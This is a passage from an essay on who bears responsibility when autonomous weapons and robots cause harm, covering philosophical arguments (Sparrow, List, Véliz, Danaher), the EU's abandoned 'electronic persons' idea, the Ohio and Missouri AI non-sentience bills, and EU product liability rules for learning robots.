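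If a weapon has only operational autonomy, then, the only deaths for which no one is to blame are those that happen even though everyone took reasonable care. Sparrow's principle does not rule out a weapon because of such deaths. He accepts that no one could justly be held responsible for some accidents in war, and objects only to weapons that make it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible.

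In practice, the greater danger may be that someone is responsible but nobody can prove it. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) mentions Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box" that would continuously record a robot's sensor readings and internal states, as a flight recorder does for an aircraft. Such a record would provide some of the traceability that the UN experts dropped from their text in 2026.

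### Whether the machine could be to blame

Sparrow considers punishing a robot by docking its wages, restraining it, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. These might satisfy a desire for revenge, but he argues that they would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot if it later turned out to be innocent. A robot that met this standard would be a moral person. Sending it to war to save soldiers' lives would make no sense, because its life would matter as much as theirs.

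Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, questions whether responsibility requires suffering by looking at corporations. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found the company sloppy at every level, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List argues that the company itself should have answered for its procedures, for instance by losing assets or its permission to operate.

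List argues that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions. It must be able to judge right and wrong and act on that judgment, have the information it needs to do so, and control its choices. A well-run company can meet these conditions through its ethics committee and compliance department, and outsiders can argue with it and get reasons in reply. None of this requires the company to feel anything. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet the same conditions, but he says existing systems do not.

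He therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take over that responsibility. Where neither is realistic, owners or operators could be liable for all harm, regardless of fault. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring a "moral" AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. He adds that responsibility can be transferred only by applying existing rules for groups, so AI does not require new ones.

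The comparison with corporations supports holding robots responsible less than it seems to. A company's reasons come from the people who work there, and a fine hurts it because shareholders and managers mind losing money. List responds to the point about reasons by saying that a machine might achieve the same thing by another mechanism. That is possible, but no one has shown it, and a drone without sentience still wouldn't mind being fined.

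The comparison does reveal an omission in Sparrow's argument, which considers the programmers, the commander and the machine, but not the army or the manufacturer as organisations. The Patriot shootdowns had causes in training, testing and procurement that no single officer controlled. An army can answer for all of them by explaining what happened, paying compensation, and changing how it trains people and buys weapons. If Sparrow objects that an army cannot suffer, he also has to say that nobody can hold a state responsible for a war crime, which very few people believe.

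Véliz comes to the opposite conclusion from List about machines. Her article appeared four months before his and argues mainly against Floridi and Sanders, who hold that something without a mind can be a moral agent. She asks the reader to imagine a "moral zombie", a creature that behaves exactly like a moral person. It gives to charity and sometimes betrays people, but it has no conscious experience, so it feels no pain, pleasure, guilt or empathy. Véliz argues that it is not a moral agent, because one cannot understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain.

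Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry heavy shopping. A person might offer because she knows how aching arms feel. For the robot, the sight of someone struggling with bags is only an instruction. It does not care about the person's arms, and Véliz holds that beings that cannot care about anything cannot act for moral reasons. She adds that one can program an algorithm but can't *persuade* it. That claim was easier to demonstrate in 2021, because a chatbot will now often change its answer when a user gives it a good reason. Véliz's supporters would have to argue that the chatbot is processing the words without grasping why the reason matters.

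Véliz and Sparrow both require sentience, Sparrow so that punishment can hurt the offender and Véliz so that the offender can understand the offence. Corporations are a weaker counterexample to Véliz's version, because the people in a company can supply the understanding. Her version is still open to doubt, because someone could learn from other people's testimony that pain is terrible and refuse to inflict it. She and List would disagree about whether that would be real moral understanding.

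The disagreement between List and Véliz makes no difference to any weapon in use today, because List thinks that current systems fail his conditions and Véliz thinks that algorithms lack what moral agency requires. The machine's lack of responsibility also does not mean that no one is responsible. Nobody concludes that a murder has no culprit just because the rifle is not responsible for it.

### Someone to punish

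In 2016 the legal philosopher John Danaher described a related problem, the retribution gap. When a robot does serious harm, people will want to punish someone, but there may be no one who deserves it. The retribution gap includes this desire to punish, while the responsibility gap concerns only whether anyone is to blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* lists Danaher, Matthias and Sparrow among the writers who have discussed the objection that there is no appropriate subject of punishment.

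Compensation would not necessarily close this gap. After the bombing of the soldiers in foil blankets, the army might pay their families, publish the cause and withdraw the software. A soldier's mother could accept all of that and still want someone imprisoned. Kahn's experiment suggests that some people would direct their anger at the machine, since most of his students held Robovie accountable to some degree. Scrapping the aircraft might satisfy them, but it would not count as punishment by Sparrow's standard.

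The other danger is that a court or an army will satisfy the demand for punishment by punishing whoever was nearest, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The demand doesn't show that anyone deserves punishment, but it is a reason to find out quickly and publicly what each person knew, because families who get no explanation are likely to suspect that the army is protecting somebody.

Sparrow thinks the families are entitled to that explanation, and that killing people without anyone being answerable for it treats them like vermin. By 2016 he had made this argument about respect the centre of his case. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to him, reports his new claim that autonomous weapons either fail to express respect for enemy combatants or express disrespect. It answers that the same is true of widely accepted weapons. Simpson and Müller also point out that hardly anyone now considers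 artillery disrespectful, and they expect people to get used to robots in the same way.

The comparison with artillery is convincing for soldiers who are still fighting, but weaker for those who have laid down their weapons. A gun crew that learns of a surrender can stop firing, but an aircraft whose program cannot recognise one will keep attacking unless someone can call it off.

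## Electronic persons and declared non-sentience: two proposals for the law

Only a legal person can own property, sign a contract or be sued. Humans and companies are legal persons, but robots are not. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a study of whether the most advanced robots should one day have a legal status of their own. Lawmakers in several American states instead want to ensure that no machine can ever be a legal person, and some also want to declare in law that machines cannot feel.

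### A robot that pays its own damages

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robots in 2015, and the group delivered a draft resolution in May 2016, according to *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study of the draft. The full Parliament adopted the resolution in February 2017 by more than three votes to one. It had no legal force, because the European Commission proposes EU laws and the Parliament can only ask it to do so.

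The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) defines a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without outside control, and calls this "purely technological". This is operational autonomy, and the resolution never suggests that robots feel anything. The Parliament was concerned with compensating people harmed by robots. Under the existing rules, a victim usually had to find a person who could have foreseen and avoided the harm, or prove that the robot was defective. The Parliament feared that neither would work if the robot learned from its own experience and did something no manufacturer, owner or user could have foreseen. Matthias had made much the same argument in 2004.

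The resolution asked the Commission to examine several solutions, most of them already used for cars. Producers or owners could be required to insure their robots, and a fund could cover damage by uninsured ones. A registration number could link each robot to its fund, and companies that paid into the fund could get limited liability. Only the last solution would create a new legal status, under which the most sophisticated robots would "in the long run" be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". For now, the resolution says, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

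An electronic person would need money before it could compensate anyone. Suppose a robot has a fund of €50,000 and does €200,000 worth of harm. If the robot alone is liable, the victim is left €150,000 short, whereas she could recover the full amount from an insured manufacturer. Electronic personhood could therefore leave victims worse off and protect whoever put too little in the fund. Its advantage is that a victim could claim against the robot without working out whether the hardware, the software or the owner was at fault. But compulsory insurance could do the same if the insurer paid first and settled fault with the other parties afterwards, and a robot, like a car, can be insured without being a legal person.

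In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against the idea. They denied that liability would be impossible to prove and said the claim came from an exaggerated view of robots, distorted by science fiction and sensational news. The resolution does open with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague, though its argument about compensation doesn't depend on them.

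The experts also considered three models for a robot's legal status. A robot with the legal status of a human would have rights to dignity and pay. A robot with the legal status of a company would need people to represent and direct it. A trust, in which one party manages property for another, would need a human trustee. The objection about companies is the strongest, because companies are the obvious precedent for a legal person that isn't human. A robot could also have human directors, but it would be simpler to set up a company that owns one robot, which the law already allows.

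The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. In 2019 an expert group it had appointed concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because existing people and organisations could be held responsible for the harm. The Parliament came round to this view in October 2020, in another resolution, on liability for AI. It stated that legal personality was unnecessary because the harm nearly always resulted from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system.

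### Declaring that machines cannot feel

In September 2025 Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican state representative, introduced a bill in Ohio that took the opposite approach. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* declares AI systems to be "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". It bars them from being persons, spouses, company directors or owners of property, and from being "considered to possess consciousness". Under the bill, an AI system's owner or user is responsible for harm it causes, and developers and manufacturers may also be liable if a defect caused the harm.

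Missouri's AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, Senate Bill 1012, has much the same wording. The Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012*, an early version, adds that nobody can avoid liability by blaming harm "solely" on a system's "autonomous or emergent behavior". One of its sentences is misworded and, read literally, means that no government entity shall be considered to possess consciousness.

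Neither bill is law. Ohio's bill had three hearings in autumn 2025, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists no vote. Claggett chairs the committee considering it. After the November 2026 election, he said that none of the committee's eight AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. The legislature has until mid-December to act.

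Missouri's bill got further. The state Senate passed it on 6 May 2026, but a House committee voted against it six days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence*. Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026) reports that the only AI measure the legislature passed that year restricted the advertising of AI as therapy.

Some states have passed narrower laws. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah deny personhood to AI, along with animals and parts of the natural environment, without mentioning sentience. California has a law about blame that mentions neither sentience nor personhood.

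| Law or bill | On sentience | On personhood | On who pays for harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio House Bill 469 | AI has none | AI can't have it | Owner or user, and the maker for defects | In committee |
| Missouri Senate Bill 1012 | AI has none | AI can't have it | Much the same, and no blaming the AI alone | Failed in May 2026 |
| Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) | Nothing | AI can't have it | Nothing | In force |
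| California (2026) | Nothing | Nothing | A defendant can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously | In force |

### Feeling, standing and paying

The Ohio and Missouri bills combine a factual claim (AI systems do not feel), a denial of rights (they cannot be persons) and a liability rule (people and companies pay for the harm). *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the official summary for Ohio's legislators, presents the denial of rights as a consequence of the factual claim. It notes that the bill declares AI nonsentient, then says that "as such" AI may not be a person, a spouse or a company officer. But the law already covers every combination of feeling and personhood, including persons that do not feel and feeling beings that are not persons.

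| | Can it feel? | Is it a legal person? | Who usually pays for the harm it does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee at work | Yes | Yes | The employer, sometimes with the employee |
| A dog | Yes | No | The owner or keeper |
| A company | No | Yes | The company |
| A robot vacuum cleaner | No | No | The maker if it is defective, the owner if she was careless |

A company is a legal person even though it has no feelings, so a legislature could make robots legal persons even if everyone agreed that they feel nothing. List also used the example of companies to argue that a machine might be responsible without suffering. Sentience does not guarantee legal personhood either, because dogs feel pain and the law does not treat them as persons.

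Who pays for damage is also a separate question from whether a robot is a person or can suffer. Under Idaho law, an AI system is not a person, but a court there would still have to decide whether the owner or the manufacturer should pay for an accident. If scientists proved that a household robot could suffer, its owner could still owe a neighbour for a window it broke, as she would if her dog had broken it.

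### What the declaration adds

The sponsors' main concern is that people will blame machines for harm that humans caused. Claggett wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind" (Evans, 2025, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*). Senator Joe Nicola, who sponsored Missouri's bill, told a hearing that state law would not let anyone say "It's the machine's fault", according to Government Technology. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard proposed a ban on AI personhood because he feared that companies would blame their self-driving cars for crashes. He said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026).

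Companies do sometimes argue that their AI is responsible instead of them. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of a passenger whom Air Canada's website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this argument remarkable and ordered Air Canada to pay, without needing a statute about AI. A small Canadian claim doesn't bind American courts, but it suggests that ordinary law can already reject the argument. A legislature that wants certainty can pass a rule like California's, which bars the argument without any statement about what machines feel.

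The marriage ban got the most attention and some ridicule. Claggett pointed out that a woman in Japan had just held a wedding with an AI partner. Supporters also say the ban would stop an AI system from making medical or financial decisions as someone's spouse. That aim is sensible, but the ban on personhood and the section on marriage already achieve it.

Claggett also told Evans that the bill is trying to define "what will forever and always be non-sentient", because humans are made in the image of God and machines are not. Alexander and Simon (2025), a human rights lawyer and a philosopher, object in *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* that whether something has feelings is a question of fact and not for the law to decide. They agree that today's AI is probably not sentient and that nobody should be able to marry a chatbot, but the law can ban marriage to animals without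 declaring that animals feel nothing. Under the Ohio bill, no test could ever count as evidence that a machine was conscious. Alexander and Simon contrast the bill with American model rules on brain death, which set out criteria that experts can review as knowledge improves.

The Ohio bill's sections on marriage, property and liability would all work the same without its declaration of non-sentience. The declaration would matter only if someone asked a court to protect a machine for its own sake, for instance from cruelty, and it would then end the case before the court heard any evidence. That makes it harder to defend as a legal convention. The rule that people become adults at 18, whatever their maturity, is also a convention, but courts need it to know whose contracts to enforce.

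Alexander and Simon also worry that a veteran with an AI-driven artificial limb might lose the right to marry. This is less convincing, because the bill defines a person as including any "natural person", and someone with an artificial limb is still one. The bill's definition of AI is broad, though. Evans reports that Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, said it would cover spellcheck and GPS navigation. It would probably also cover a robot vacuum cleaner that plans its route. Scott would also replace "sentience" with "consciousness", since animals are sentient but do not make rational decisions. Changing the word would not help the liability rules, because employers pay for harm caused by their employees even though employees are conscious.

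Other parts of the bills would do more. Both would let a victim seek damages from a parent company that had deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying them. An electronic person with a small fund would let a company avoid damages in the same way. Under both bills, labelling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not excuse anyone from liability. Bos (2026), in *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, objected on behalf of NetChoice, a technology trade association, that this would discourage companies from investing in safety. But the Missouri committee's version rejected only the label as a defence and directed owners to document their testing and risk controls, so real safety work would still have helped a defendant.

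### A home robot after an update

Product liability law usually decides the case when a household robot hurts someone, and critics of the Ohio bill disagree about what that law covers. TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, says existing law already deals with defective design. Scott says product liability generally doesn't cover software because software is not tangible property. The version of Missouri's bill that reached the House declared AI systems to be products. Bos called that unworkable because developers could be liable for properties that emerge unpredictably.

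The European Union has chosen to make manufacturers liable. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985 and is due to apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A victim has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Robots placed on the market before then stay under the old rules, but 1X does not expect to deliver NEO outside the United States before 2027, so the new rules should cover European buyers.

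Suppose a family in Lyon buys a home robot from a Californian manufacturer in 2027. A year later, the manufacturer sends an overnight update that makes the robot carry things faster. The next evening, it turns sharply while carrying a tray, knocks a visitor over and breaks her wrist.

The visitor can claim even though she never bought the robot or agreed to its terms. The directive covers her injury and damage to her belongings, except those she uses only for work. Because the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim against the robot's importer.

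She must then show a defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court would consider the instructions, the uses the manufacturer could foresee (including use around guests) and the robot's ability to keep learning after the sale. Under the 1985 rules, the manufacturer could have replied that the robot was safe when it left the factory. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the manufacturer's failure to supply an update the robot needed to stay safe. The defence remains if the family neglected to install an update that the manufacturer supplied.

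The result is similar if there was no update and the robot had learned over several months that passing close to chairs saved time. The Parliament had considered electronic persons for this very case, but the directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

Proof would still be hard, since the manufacturer has the robot's logs and the visitor does not. In the Key Largo case, the plaintiffs had to hire a forensic expert to recover data from the Tesla. Under the directive, a visitor with enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it holds. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the injury. If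 the software is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, or its link to her injury, once she shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log showing that she had grabbed the tray.

The manufacturer might also blame the family for ignoring a warning to keep guests away from the robot. That would not reduce what the visitor can recover from the manufacturer, although her own carelessness could. This rule protects victims better than the one in Florida, where Tesla owed only its third of the compensatory damages. The manufacturer could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence. The defence might leave the victim of a learning robot without compensation. But a company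 can't establish it just by showing that its own tests found nothing, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered.

The Ohio bill would treat the same accident differently. It holds "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm, apparently even if they were not careless, and holds the manufacturer liable for defects. Since the bill defines an owner as anyone who creates, controls or operates a system, the manufacturer might count as one, but the family certainly would. The visitor could therefore end up suing the family first, although the bill is meant to stop companies from avoiding liability by blaming their machines.

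### Carelessness and combat

Product liability covers defects but not every careless use of a robot. If a 1X employee had been steering the robot in Expert Mode when it hit the visitor, she would more naturally claim that the employee was negligent, and 1X, as the employer, would usually pay.

In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to cover careless uses of AI. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output, and they could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A victim who blames a company for using a sound AI system carelessly therefore depends on national negligence law.

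Victims of military robots can rarely bring either kind of claim. A state is generally immune in other countries' courts for what its forces do in war, and American law bars claims against the government over combat in wartime. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the United States and companies that built the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both. The United States paid the families in 1996 under a settlement with Iran, without accepting legal liability.
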